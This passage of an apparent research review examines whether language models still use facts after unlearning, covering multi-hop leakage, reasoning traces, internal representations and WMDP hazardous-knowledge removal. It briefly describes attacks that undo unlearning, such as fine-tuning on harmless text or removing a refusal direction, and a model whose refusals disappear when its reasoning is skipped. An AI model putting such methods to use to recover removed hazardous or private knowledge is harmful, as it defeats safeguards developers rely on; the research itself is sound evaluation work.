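If a fact's rating drops from 5 to 3, that fact contributes (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. A UES of 1 means the judge could no longer infer any target, 0 means no change on average, and a negative score means the targets became easier to infer. For comparison, the researchers also calculate a direct version, in which the judge sees only the target triple and the model's confidence in it.

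The paper also reports recall, which it defines as the share of the original supporting facts that the model still has after unlearning. A lower figure therefore means more removal, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' measure. The paper also measures local consistency, the share of 2,000 neighbouring triples on which the model gives the same answer as before unlearning. A fact the model never knew counts as preserved if the model still doesn't know it.

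### How much the supporting facts matter

The researchers chose 200 targets that each model knew and tested five unlearning methods on a Llama model with eight billion parameters and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained with either plain sentences or the same kind of yes-or-no questions used in the test, and updated either all the weights or only a small set of added weights (LoRA), for a total of 40 combinations.

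Including the supporting facts lowered the UES in all 40 combinations, and by at least 20% in 33 of them. The median fall was about 0.08 on a scale where complete removal scores 1. The percentages can be misleading because many of the direct scores were already close to zero. For Llama trained on random labels, the supporting facts lowered the UES by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007, but the method had hardly removed anything by either score. One of the results for gradient ascent on Qwen went from −0.020 to −0.093, which the paper lists as a 365% decrease. The UES for SCRUB, another method, fell from 0.715 to 0.516 on Qwen, a much larger change in absolute terms but only a 28% drop.

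The most useful comparisons are those where unlearning removed a lot without badly damaging the model. With NPO on Llama, using questions and LoRA, the UES fell 15%, from 0.690 to 0.585, when supporting facts were included. That was the highest UES with supporting facts of any run whose local consistency stayed above 80%. A direct test would have overstated the removal, but not by much. The model retained only 6.3% of the original supporting facts, yet the judge's ratings fell by only 58.5% on average. A single surviving chain may often be enough to deduce the removed fact, and the model may also have accepted new triples that are not counted in this recall figure.

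Some runs scored higher because they also damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained facts, achieved a UES of 0.904 on Llama when it updated all the weights and used questions, but only 17.5% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 63.3% to 62.7%, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

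Longer training did not close the gap between the direct and indirect scores. Training Llama on sentences mostly preserved its other knowledge, and the gap grew as training continued. The gap narrowed when larger forget sets began to damage the model's knowledge of the supporting facts and the rest of its local knowledge.

#### The Brookfield Place example

One of the removed facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy of this triple from 0.252 to 1.127, above the threshold. But the model still accepted that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.512, up from 0.134) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (0.441, up from 0.110). The judge inferred the removed fact from these two triples.

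The inference is plausible but much less certain than those drawn from the family rules. An architecture firm could be known for its work for a property company without having designed every building the company owns. It is also unclear how much the model had forgotten the target fact. An entropy of 1.127 is compatible with a probability of about 70% for "Yes", so the model may still have favoured the right answer.

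In other examples from the paper, the supporting fact is close to a rewording of the target. The model had supposedly unlearned that Alexander Morten played for Wanderers F.C., but accepted that he worked there. For a footballer these are nearly the same fact, and a paraphrased direct question would probably have shown that the model retained it. The example of Bridgewater Township in New Jersey involves a real inference. The model accepted that the township borders Bernardsville and that Bernardsville is in Somerset County, and the judge concluded from this that Bridgewater is in Somerset County too. This inference is weak because neighbouring towns can be in different counties.

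#### What an outsider would have to know

The method probably overstates what an outsider could learn, because the search uses both the subject and the object of the removed fact. The program queries the model about specific pairs of entities and keeps only the paths that lead to the correct object. Someone who did not already suspect that B+H Architects designed Brookfield Place would have to test many other buildings, and might find equally good support in the model for some of them. The search also conflicts with Feng and colleagues' principle that a test should add as little information as possible.

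A simple control would be to run the same search for false targets, such as the claim that the firm designed some other Toronto tower. If the judge often rated those 3 or higher, its ratings of the true targets would be weak evidence of what an outsider could discover. The control matters most for facts the model is unsure about. Unlearning appeared more effective when the researchers used only lower-entropy facts, and they concluded that even low-confidence facts can leak a target. They may be right, but uncertain facts are also the most likely to be wrong, and an outsider would have trouble telling which to trust.

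The search can miss real evidence because it covers only relations and entities in YAGO3-10 and paths of up to three facts. The researchers also acknowledge that a real adversary might reason better than their judge.

### Could the unlearned model do this itself?

Some tests ask the unlearned model to combine facts. In the chained questions of *Erasing Without Remembering*, the removed fact is a step toward the answer, so they don't test whether the model can deduce that fact from others. A model could fail at using the removed fact in a chain but succeed at deducing it, or the reverse.

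A researcher could test this directly with the family data by removing the target, asking the model to write down who Camila's husband and Wyatt's father are, and then asking how Camila and Wyatt are related. The researcher would also ask a reference model trained on everything except the target the same questions. If both models answer "child", the supporting facts are enough to explain the answer, and the removal may have been perfect. If only the unlearned model answers "child", some trace of the target probably remains.

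The result would probably depend on whether the model could write out its steps, as GPT-4o's results did on two-hop questions. The models in the family study are much weaker, and some might fail even when given both supporting facts. A current leading model should easily make the deduction about Camila and Wyatt.

### Facts that training never stated

During training, a model can also work out a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The fine-tuned model could say that the unknown city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without distances in the prompt or written reasoning. In a similar experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of a function could give its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially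 in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

These experiments did not test unlearning, but they are relevant to the idea that a developer can remove a fact by deleting every document that states it and then retraining. The retrained model may still infer the fact if other documents contain enough clues. Unlike in the family study, the inference takes place in the weights, so there may be no intermediate answers to notice.

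Scattered clues also make removal sets much larger. Distances from two known cities usually leave two possible locations for another city, and a third distance determines which is right. If a model has 100 such distances, blocking the deduction means removing at least 98 of them along with the target. The remaining two might still reveal the location to someone with a map, if only one of the two possible locations has a city. In the family example, removing one supporting fact is enough.

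### Knowledge that comes back through the prompt

Removed knowledge can also return in the prompt, which Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues call "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning* (2024). Language models can use information in a prompt without further training, so a user who supplies the removed knowledge can get the model to behave as if unlearning had never happened. The researchers argue that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model does with this knowledge, and that developers would still need to filter content. The paper is mainly conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. But models that search the web or read a user's files constantly receive outside information, which may include the removed knowledge.

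What a test reveals about a model's retained knowledge depends on which facts the prompt supplies. If the prompt states that Wyatt is Camila's child, a correct answer shows only that the model can repeat the prompt. If it gives the marriage and father facts, a correct answer shows that the model can reason about families. If it gives only the marriage fact and the model still names Wyatt, the father fact or the target fact probably came from the weights.

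Giving the same prompt to a reference model helps distinguish these last two possibilities. A reference model that has the father fact will also name Wyatt once the prompt states the marriage, so only a higher success rate in the unlearned model than in the reference model would be evidence that the target itself survived.

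## Why can a fact stay usable when direct recall fails?

Nobody has yet established why unlearned models answer some multi-hop questions after failing the direct one. Shah and colleagues offer the most detailed explanation. They propose that direct and multi-hop questions rely on different layers of the model, and that unlearning mainly disrupts the layers used for direct questions. Their measurements fit this idea but don't test it. Three other explanations fit much of the same evidence: the model may hold more than one copy of the fact, unlearning may suppress only the output, or multi-hop questions may share too few words with the forget set for unlearning to affect them.

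### How a model chains facts internally

These language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represent each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3-8B. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP step, which processes each vector separately and seems to do much of the fact recall. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector after the final layer.

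The layers run in a fixed order. A model that answers a two-hop question immediately, without writing any steps, therefore has to find the bridge entity early enough for later layers to look up the second fact. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They used a method called Patchscopes to find out which entity a vector represents:

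1. Run the prompt and save the vector for one token at one layer, such as "Imagine" at layer 9.
2. Give the model a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions (Syria is a country in the Middle East, Samsung is a South Korean company) and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue. If it writes about John Lennon, the saved vector contained enough information to identify him.

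The researchers repeated this for every layer. At the last token of the first hop ("Imagine" in the example), they could decode the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it had answered correctly. When Llama-3-8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared there at layer 9 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token of the prompt around layer 13 or 14. Blocking attention between these two tokens often changed the output, which suggests the model was passing information about the bridge forward.

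Models sometimes recall both facts separately but still get the two-hop question wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that the bridge, the entity linking the two facts, may emerge only after the layers that hold the second fact. To test this, they inserted a vector from a later layer at an earlier one and reran the model from there. This "back-patching" corrected 32 to 66% of the wrong answers, so the models often had the information they needed but no suitable layers left to use it.

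That range is an upper estimate, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some of the successes may have been luck. The timing evidence is mixed. The bridge appeared later in failed questions than in successful ones for four models, but slightly earlier for the other two.

Patchscopes can reveal what a vector contains, but not whether the model uses that information. It also misses some answers, finding them at the last token in only 71 to 86% of the cases where models answered correctly. And it may make a step appear to happen earlier than it does, since the layers that process the second prompt could complete a lookup that was unfinished in the saved vector.

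### How much hidden chaining to expect

The language models tested so far can connect facts internally, but not reliably. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested the two hops separately in Llama 2, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the first hop, they replaced another song title with "Superstition" and checked whether this raised the probability of the singer, Stevie Wonder, in the model's inner layers. It did in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

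For the second hop, they adjusted a vector to represent Wonder more strongly and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when the question about his mother named Wonder directly. It did in about 60% of cases, where chance would again give 50%.

Both tests succeeded together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But if the two results were unrelated, they would coincide in

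0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

of cases, so the average gives no sign that success on the first hop made success on the second more likely. Some kinds of question did much better. With the largest model, 12 of the 52 kinds passed both tests in more than 64% of cases. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

These tests did not rule out shortcuts, such as a direct association between a song and its singer's mother. Yang and colleagues filtered out most shortcuts in a later study. They found the bridge entity inside the model more often for the kinds of question that models answered well, such as those whose bridge was a country rather than a year. They criticised Biran and colleagues for controlling only one kind of shortcut. Biran and colleagues had dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the prompt missing, but had not checked whether the subject and the answer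 appeared together in training text.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested models on invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each worded 30 ways. They also trained the models on worked examples of two-hop questions about other invented people. The models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their steps. When they had to answer immediately, without those steps, they did no better than chance on new pairs of facts.

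Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this by training Llama's earlier layers on the first facts and its later layers on the second, so that the model would use them in the right order. Accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity internally did not help either.

Two changes did help. Llama answered some questions correctly when both facts appeared in the same training document, although it may only have learned to link the first entity to the last. It also answered some correctly when only the first fact was invented and it already knew the second from its original training. For example, it learned a fictional person's favourite programming language and then had to say who created that language. Accuracy was about 20% on these two-hop questions and about 65% on direct questions about the second fact, so the model could use perhaps a third of the second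 facts it knew in two-hop answers.

These results make it harder to explain some of the unlearning evidence as hidden chaining. TOFU's invented authors also exist only in fine-tuning data, yet Shah and colleagues' original Llama model answered 86.3% of two-hop questions about them. Balesni and colleagues' results would predict far lower accuracy if the model had to combine separately learned facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Perhaps many of the linked facts appeared in the same training example, or one fact in each chain was general knowledge. Selecting questions that the original model could answer would also have favoured easier chains.

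### The layer explanation

Shah and colleagues applied Patchscopes to two of their questions about Stephen King. The direct question names *The Shining*, while the two-hop question names only its protagonist, Jack Torrance. In direct questions, the answer mostly emerged in the middle layers. In two-hop questions, the first entity (*The Shining*) emerged in layers 1 to 11 and the second (Stephen King) in layers 12 to 32.

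One explanation is that unlearning targets the middle layers, where the model usually resolves direct questions. With a two-hop question, the model looks up the removed fact in later layers, because it first has to work out which book the question means. If those layers can also supply the author of *The Shining*, the model may still answer "Stephen King".

The measurements come from the model before unlearning, so they show where it normally retrieves the answers but not what unlearning changed. Shah and colleagues call the result a "candidate explanation" in their analysis, although their abstract presents it more firmly. The two layer ranges also overlap, since layers 12 to 32 make up almost two-thirds of the model and include much of its middle.

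A bigger problem for this explanation is that the same pattern appeared with methods that don't change the model's weights. One of the 12 methods was a prompt telling the model that it no longer knew the person, and accuracy still rose from 14.7% on one-hop questions to 28.5% on three-hop ones. ULD, which subtracts an assistant model's scores from the main model's output, produced a similar rise. Weight changes concentrated in the middle layers cannot explain either result, so something else must contribute.

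The layer explanation works better when the removed fact is the second link in the chain, as in Shah and colleagues' example, because the model looks up that link late. In the Tesla example, the removed fact is the first link. A transformer processes text from left to right, so by the time it reaches "Tesla" in "the birthplace of the chief executive of Tesla", it has processed nearly the same words as in a direct question about the chief executive. If unlearning has broken the lookup for the direct question, the layer explanation gives little reason to expect it to work here.

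#### What would test it

Researchers could start by applying Patchscopes to an unlearned model on facts where it fails the direct question but answers the two-hop one. If the layer explanation is right, "Stephen King" should be missing from the middle layers on the direct question but appear in later layers on the two-hop question. The second Patchscopes prompt should run in the original model, because the unlearned one might fail to write the name even if the saved vector represented King.

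Researchers could get stronger evidence by repeating the unlearning, once changing only the late layers and once changing only the middle layers. If Shah and colleagues are right, changing the late layers should reduce two-hop accuracy more than direct accuracy, and changing the middle layers should do the opposite. Researchers could also test two-hop questions about retained facts to see whether the late-layer changes had broken the model's general ability to chain facts.

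Researchers could also copy the original weights back into the unlearned model a few layers at a time. If restoring only the middle layers brought back the direct answers, that would support the claim that unlearning had impaired direct recall mainly in those layers.

### More than one copy

The layer explanation works only if the late layers can supply the removed fact, so it is partly a claim that the model has more than one copy of the fact, or at least more than one way to retrieve it.

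*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models learn to recall a fact separately from learning to combine it with other facts. The study trained small eight-layer transformers from scratch on artificial facts. The training data included every fact on its own, and some of the facts in two-hop questions as well. The models could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had been part of a two-hop question in training. If they had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

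Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what the upper layers learn during training. For a direct question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into output. For a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity and must look up the second fact themselves, which training on direct questions does not teach them to do. When the researchers trained the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as internal vectors rather than words, two-hop accuracy rose substantially.

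To check that the upper layers used the bridge entity, the researchers replaced its vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training, the models usually still gave the right answer. When the researchers added random noise to the vector instead, accuracy dropped. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it shows that changing the vector changes the answer.

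The findings fit Balesni and colleagues' result that a model can sometimes chain a new fact with an old one, but not two new facts. A well-known fact has probably appeared in many contexts during training, including some that required the model to use it as a second step, while a new fact learned from direct statements has not appeared in contexts of that kind.

If large models work the same way, unlearning could remove the direct use of a fact but leave its use as a second link intact. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test unlearning, and their models were tiny compared with Llama. The separation is also reassuring in one way, because a fact that the model learned only from direct statements may never have been usable as a second link.

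A model may also have stored the whole chain as a single fact. If so, as Yang and colleagues point out, editing the simpler facts that make up the chain will not be enough to remove it.

### Suppressed output

Unlearning may stop a model from writing an answer without removing the information behind it. For example, a model that has learned not to write "Musk" could still represent him internally and use that to answer "Pretoria" when asked where Tesla's CEO was born.

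*Erasing Without Remembering* looked for this kind of hidden knowledge in Phi and Llama 2 after gradient ascent. At each layer, it ranked the first token of the correct answer among all possible next tokens. The token's rank rose sharply in the middle layers, which the paper takes as evidence that the models still held the facts there. But the rank also remained high in the final layers. If unlearning had suppressed only the output, the rank should have fallen again near the end. The result looks more like incomplete unlearning than hidden knowledge, especially as gradient ascent had left many of the direct answers intact.

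Dahal and colleagues' result for Llama-3-8B is a better example. The model stopped writing the answers but still gave them fairly high probabilities. That result is questionable, and even if it holds up, it shows suppression blocking both direct and multi-hop answers.

Yong and colleagues found a clear gap between outputs and inner layers, though in image classifiers rather than language models. After unlearning with a method called SCRUB, a classifier recognised none of the images in the forgotten class and 99% of the others, as a model retrained without that class would. But it arranged the forgotten images differently inside. Its similarity to retrained models was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means the same internal arrangement, while retrained models averaged 0.80 when compared with one another.

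An unlearned model can differ from a retrained one without retaining the forgotten class. Another method, UNSIR, had a similarity of only 0.02, but it had also cut accuracy on the retained classes to 28%, so much of the difference was probably damage. Yong and colleagues' relearning tests give stronger evidence of retention. They briefly trained the unlearned classifiers on a few forgotten images and report that the leftover differences helped the models recover the class faster. No comparable experiment has shown that such differences explain multi-hop answers in language models.

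### An audit of the inner layers

A 2026 audit measured what remains inside unlearned language models more directly. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, asked how well a model's internal vectors reveal whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let Y be that yes-or-no label, B the original model's vector for the text and U the unlearned model's vector. The information each vector carries about the label, written I, splits into two parts:

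I(Y; B) = information only in B + shared information

I(Y; U) = information only in U + shared information.

Unlearning removed the part found only in B. Goel and colleagues call the shared part residual knowledge. To estimate it, they trained a simple classifier on each model's final hidden layer and pushed the two classifiers to make the same predictions. This gives a lower bound on the residual knowledge.

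On TOFU, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.41 bits of residual knowledge after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for a retrained model. For comparison, a perfect answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 1 bit. Gemma and Qwen models gave similar results.

Goel and colleagues then measured how residual knowledge correlated with the success of two attacks that try to undo unlearning. One fine-tunes the model on a small amount of harmless text, and the other removes an internal direction associated with refusing. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the attacks and model families. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data correlated with the attacks' success at only 0.24 to 0.51.

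These correlations suggest that the residual information is related to something an attacker can recover. They are far from perfect, though. An ordinary correlation of 0.45 would account for 20% of the variation in attack success, and one of 0.71 for about 50%. (The paper also describes the figures as regression coefficients, which would need a different interpretation.)

The audit also provides little information about individual facts. A vector might indicate that a question concerns a forgotten author without containing the author's birthplace. Goel and colleagues did not ask multi-hop questions, so their ranking of methods may not apply to indirect use. In their audit, RMU left the least residual knowledge and gradient ascent the most, but in the Tsinghua team's experiments on another Llama model of the same size, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on chained questions far more than RMU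 did. The data and settings differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but a model with a low residual score may still be able to use the fact in a chain.

### Unfamiliar wording

The simplest explanation is that unlearning teaches a model to react to particular words. A question about Jack Torrance mentions neither Stephen King nor *The Shining*, so it may not trigger the learned reaction. A three-hop question that describes Torrance only as a hotel's winter caretaker has even less in common with the forget set.

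This would explain why Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with methods that don't change the model's weights. A model can more easily follow a prompt to forget King when the question is obviously about King, and ULD's assistant model has learned to recognise the material in the forget set. The format effects Ye and colleagues measured also show that unlearning can apply narrowly.

Light rewording, however, makes much less difference than adding a hop. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, the average probability of a paraphrased answer after gradient ascent was 9.5% for the original questions and 10.8% for the reworded ones. The gap was no more than 1.4 percentage points for any method. In earlier results from the same benchmark, chained questions also recovered far more than rephrased ones. Either small changes in wording are not enough to get around unlearning, or chaining itself helps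 recover the fact.

Shah and colleagues also prompted the models to break two-hop questions into written steps, which should make them write the title that the question leaves out. If unfamiliar wording were the whole explanation, writing "*The Shining*" should have made the model more likely to fail. Average accuracy barely changed, from 27.0% to 26.9%. This counts against the wording explanation only if the prompt led the models to write the title, and some may already have been writing out steps without it.

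### Predictions that differ

The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different leaks.

| Explanation | Where the fact should survive best | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Different layers | When it is the second link in the chain | Equal survival as the first link, or no effect from changing the late layers |
| Several copies | When training text used it in many contexts | Equal survival of facts learned in only one form |
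| Suppressed output | When its object is a bridge that the model need not write | Inner layers that contain no more of the fact than a reference model's |
| Unfamiliar wording | When the question shares few words with the forget set, even with one hop | A large gap between direct and multi-hop questions with equally unfamiliar wording |

Comparing results by the removed fact's position in the chain is the most useful test, because the layer and suppression explanations make opposite predictions about it. The existing evidence is mixed. In the knowledge-editing experiment on GPT-J, old answers survived better than average when the edited fact came late in the chain, as the layer explanation predicts. In *FaithUn*, the removed fact always came first, yet unlearning still affected multi-hop questions much less selectively than direct ones. This result fits the suppression explanation better,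 though many of the multi-hop questions were easy to guess.

Balesni and colleagues' mix of real and invented facts could provide a cleaner test. Before unlearning, researchers would teach a model that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala. They would then remove the real fact that Martin Odersky created Scala and ask who created the invented person's favourite language. No training text could have linked the invented person to Odersky, so a correct answer could not come from a memorised chain. In a second copy of the model, they would instead remove the invented fact, which is the first step in the chain. The same question would then test the removal of either step.

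The researchers should teach the invented fact before unlearning, because later fine-tuning can bring removed knowledge back. They would also need many such pairs, because hidden chaining succeeds only about 20% of the time, so a model like Llama-3-8B would fail most of the questions even before unlearning.

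## Does removed knowledge still serve step-by-step reasoning and problem solving?

Removed knowledge often still appears in the steps a model writes before its answer, especially when unlearning trained only on the answers. It is less clear whether these steps help the model answer correctly. There is almost no direct evidence about practical problems that need a removed fact without asking for it, such as repairing a program.

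### What a written trace can give away

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. An unlearned model asked who runs Tesla could name Musk in its trace and then answer "I don't know". Anyone who can read the trace can still learn the fact. Even if the developer hides the trace, the model can use what it wrote there to work out that the person who runs Tesla was born in Pretoria.

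Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, built a benchmark for this problem from TOFU's invented authors. To get a believable reasoning trace for each of the 4,000 questions, they had GPT-4o rewrite the question to be about a real author. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answered it, and GPT-4o adapted the resulting trace to the invented author. The researchers then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the questions, traces and answers, and tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of the invented authors.

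Forgetting was scored separately for answers and reasoning traces, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The trace score compares each step of the reference trace with the most similar step the model wrote, because comparing whole traces would miss a model that still made all the same points in a different order. The score also includes GPT-4o's rating of how much unlearned information the model's trace reveals.

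With 1% of the authors in the forget set, training the model to answer "I don't know" gave a forgetting score of 0.918 for answers and 0.082 for traces. (These add up to exactly 1, which could be a copying error, but the scores with 5% of the authors, 0.772 and 0.004, show the same pattern.) The training did not target the traces, so nothing pushed the model to change them. When the researchers instead trained the model on traces whose reasoning ends in uncertainty, the trace score rose to 0.535 and the answer score fell to 0.675.

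The traces did seem to matter for the answers in one comparison. With the 1% forget set, gradient ascent on the traces alone gave an answer score of 0.569, compared with 0.370 for gradient ascent on the answers alone. But the order reversed with the 10% forget set, where the traces alone gave 0.329 and the answers alone gave 0.584.

A model's reasoning can also hide knowledge it still has. One model trained to refuse appeared to have forgotten the answers completely when it reasoned normally, but it still gave much of their content when researchers made it skip or shorten its reasoning. It had apparently learned to refuse as part of its reasoning, so developers need to test models both with and without full reasoning.

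A score of 1 is not the right ideal for any of these measures. Before the model was trained on the invented authors, its answers had a ROUGE score of 40.4% on the forget set, compared with 74.2% afterward. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) likewise found that a model trained on TOFU without the forget set often answered the forget questions correctly, including some that seem hard to guess.

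### Traces about hazardous subjects

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, looked for leaks in reasoning traces on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini classified each trace as irrelevant, adding relevant knowledge, correctly ruling out a wrong option, or pointing to the right answer. The last three categories counted as leaks. This definition is broad, since ordinary biology that nobody wanted removed could count as relevant knowledge.

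They compared RMU with their extension of it, R²MU, which also scrambles the model's internal representations of its reasoning about the subject and trains on worked mathematics to protect general reasoning. All figures are percentages, and the last column is the average of three mathematics and science tests.

| Model and method | Traces that leak | Correct WMDP answers | Other reasoning tests |
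|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, original | 72.5 | 61.8 | 52.7 |
| RMU | 19.7 | 30.7 | 49.5 |
| R²MU | 1.0 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen 14B, original | 86.5 | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 30.6 | 48.9 |
| R²MU | 0.0 | 30.7 | 63.0 |

After RMU, both models' accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but a fifth of Llama's reasoning traces and almost a third of Qwen's still leaked removed knowledge. R²MU removed nearly all of these leaks without changing accuracy. The leaked material therefore probably wasn't helping the models choose the right option, although accuracy may already have been too low to fall much further.

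A trace can also score well because it contains no reasoning. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to R-TOFU and found that the model's reasoning collapsed on 95 to 100% of the forget-set questions. In their example, the model repeats fragments of text and never reaches an answer. The mathematics scores in the table would not show this collapse because it happened on questions about the forgotten authors.

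Maccoby and Wang propose an alternative that leaves the model's weights unchanged, which they describe as mitigation rather than deletion. A small classifier checks the trace sentence by sentence, and at the first leak the system cuts the trace off and inserts a learned vector that steers the model towards "I don't know". The classifier's examples of leaks come from traces that answer the forget-set questions themselves, so the method's success against indirect use depends on whether the classifier recognises a removed fact when it appears as a step towards something else.

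### Leaks that start from a picture

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that take both images and text. They aimed to stop a person's picture from leading the model to private details. This is narrower than removing a fact, because the model should still give those details in response to permitted text questions.

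On one of the researchers' two benchmarks, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B had a reasoning leakage score of 98.9%. NPO reduced the answers' overlap with the reference from 73.1% to 54.5%, but reduced reasoning leakage only to 86.9%. R²MU reduced answer overlap to 17.4% and reasoning leakage to 54.2%, but the model lost most of its performance on retained questions, where overlap fell from 68.9% to 19.4%. The researchers' own method, VKCR, trains the model to continue from the last harmless reasoning step with different content that the picture supports. It reduced answer overlap to 31.3% and reasoning leakage to 35.3%, with 59.4% overlap on retained questions.

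The other benchmark, tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, did not show private details persisting more in reasoning traces than in answers. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained data cut reasoning leakage from 50.3% to 20.9%, while answer overlap fell only from 30.2% to 26.9%. The answers include permitted descriptions of the picture, so overlap could stay high after the private details were gone. The method also raised the rate of unsupported claims in the reasoning from 36.5% to 57.3%, as the model replaced the forgotten details with invented ones.

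As a control, the researchers gave the original model a blank image, and its leakage score on this benchmark was still 15.5%. Some of the apparent leakage in the main results may therefore come from the wording of the question or from guessing.

### How to read the gap between trace and answer

When a fact disappears from a model's answers but stays in its reasoning traces, the gap does not necessarily measure hidden memory. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, tested this on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. They taught it about 60 invented authors, with traces that restated each author's biography, and then applied NPO to the answers only. To test the model, they gave it the start of a distinctive phrase about each author and checked whether the full phrase appeared in its output.

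After unlearning, the phrase appeared in 60% of answers and 83% of reasoning traces. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the trace contained the phrase, the answer repeated the opening words of the phrase and stopped. Replacing the model's trace with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights, lowered the share of answers with the phrase to 37%. When the experiment was repeated from a different random starting point, the same replacement raised the share to 100%.

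Formatting caused a larger problem. A Llama model often left out the marker that ends the trace, so the scoring program treated its whole output as the answer, which made the gap −92 points. Treating the whole output as the trace would have made it +92.

Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that a gap neither proves nor rules out hidden memory in the weights. This seems too cautious about the traces. One trace gave an invented novelist's birthplace and date of birth, which were not in the prompt and could only have come from the weights. But the size of the gap is a poor measure of how much a model retains, because it depends on the prompt, the formatting and chance. It also matters that unlearning had never trained on the traces, as in the R-TOFU refusal experiment.

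### When the removed fact is only a step

Most of these tests ask directly for facts the model was meant to unlearn. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) comes closer to testing indirect use. Its questions describe a person without naming them and ask the model to pick another fact about the same person. One question starts from the Hyperloop, a transport concept, and the answer is Neuralink, so the obvious link is Elon Musk.

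One study tried to make Qwen3-8B forget Musk using 300 questions and answers about him. The indirect test included only questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk. After NPO, ROUGE on direct questions fell from 31.1% to 11.2%, but the model still named Musk in 92.2% of its reasoning traces and answered 64.9% of the indirect questions correctly. Accuracy on similar questions about related entities also fell, from 100% to 75.8%, so only about 11 points of the 35-point drop on the Musk questions were specific to him. Two versions of gradient ascent gave similar indirect results, but they are weaker evidence because direct ROUGE fell only to 27 to 28%.

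To test whether writing the person's name helped the model answer, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly and told it not to mention the name while reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63%. This suggests that writing the name helped, though the instruction could have disrupted the reasoning in other ways. The description of the experiment also does not make clear whether they used an unlearned model.

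For less famous people, models trained with NPO never wrote the name but still answered 60 to 90% of the indirect questions. Maharjan and Liu think these models link the two facts without going through the person. That is possible, but the models chose their answers from a list, and only a comparison with a reference model could distinguish such links from good guessing.

### Why step-by-step prompting made no difference

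Shah and colleagues found that prompting unlearned models to write out steps barely changed their average accuracy on two-hop questions. Accuracy rose for six of the 12 unlearning methods and fell for the other six, never by more than 1.4 points. With about 100 questions of each kind, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

This is consistent with the studies of reasoning traces, because Shah and colleagues scored final answers. The comparison of RMU with R²MU suggests that a trace can reveal a fact without making the answer more accurate.

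The models also differed. Shah and colleagues used an ordinary Llama model, which may have used written steps less effectively than Qwen3, a model trained to reason at length. The original Llama already answered almost all the two-hop questions without being prompted to write out steps, so it needed little help combining facts. By contrast, GPT-4o mostly failed without written steps in the earlier two-hop experiment and improved enormously with them.

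Breaking a question into steps can also lead the model back to what unlearning has suppressed, because once it has written the title *The Shining*, its next step is a direct question about the forget set. This might cancel out any benefit from shorter steps. A researcher could test this by reading the intermediate steps and checking how often the model reaches the book, names its author, and gives that name as the answer.

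### Skills that outlast the data

Yoon, Jun and No argue in their June 2026 position paper that unlearning should cover derived capabilities, the wider skills a model gained from the forget set, as well as knowledge the model can state. They apply the retraining standard, which compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. The unlearned model should lose any skill the retrained model would lack and keep any skill it would still have.

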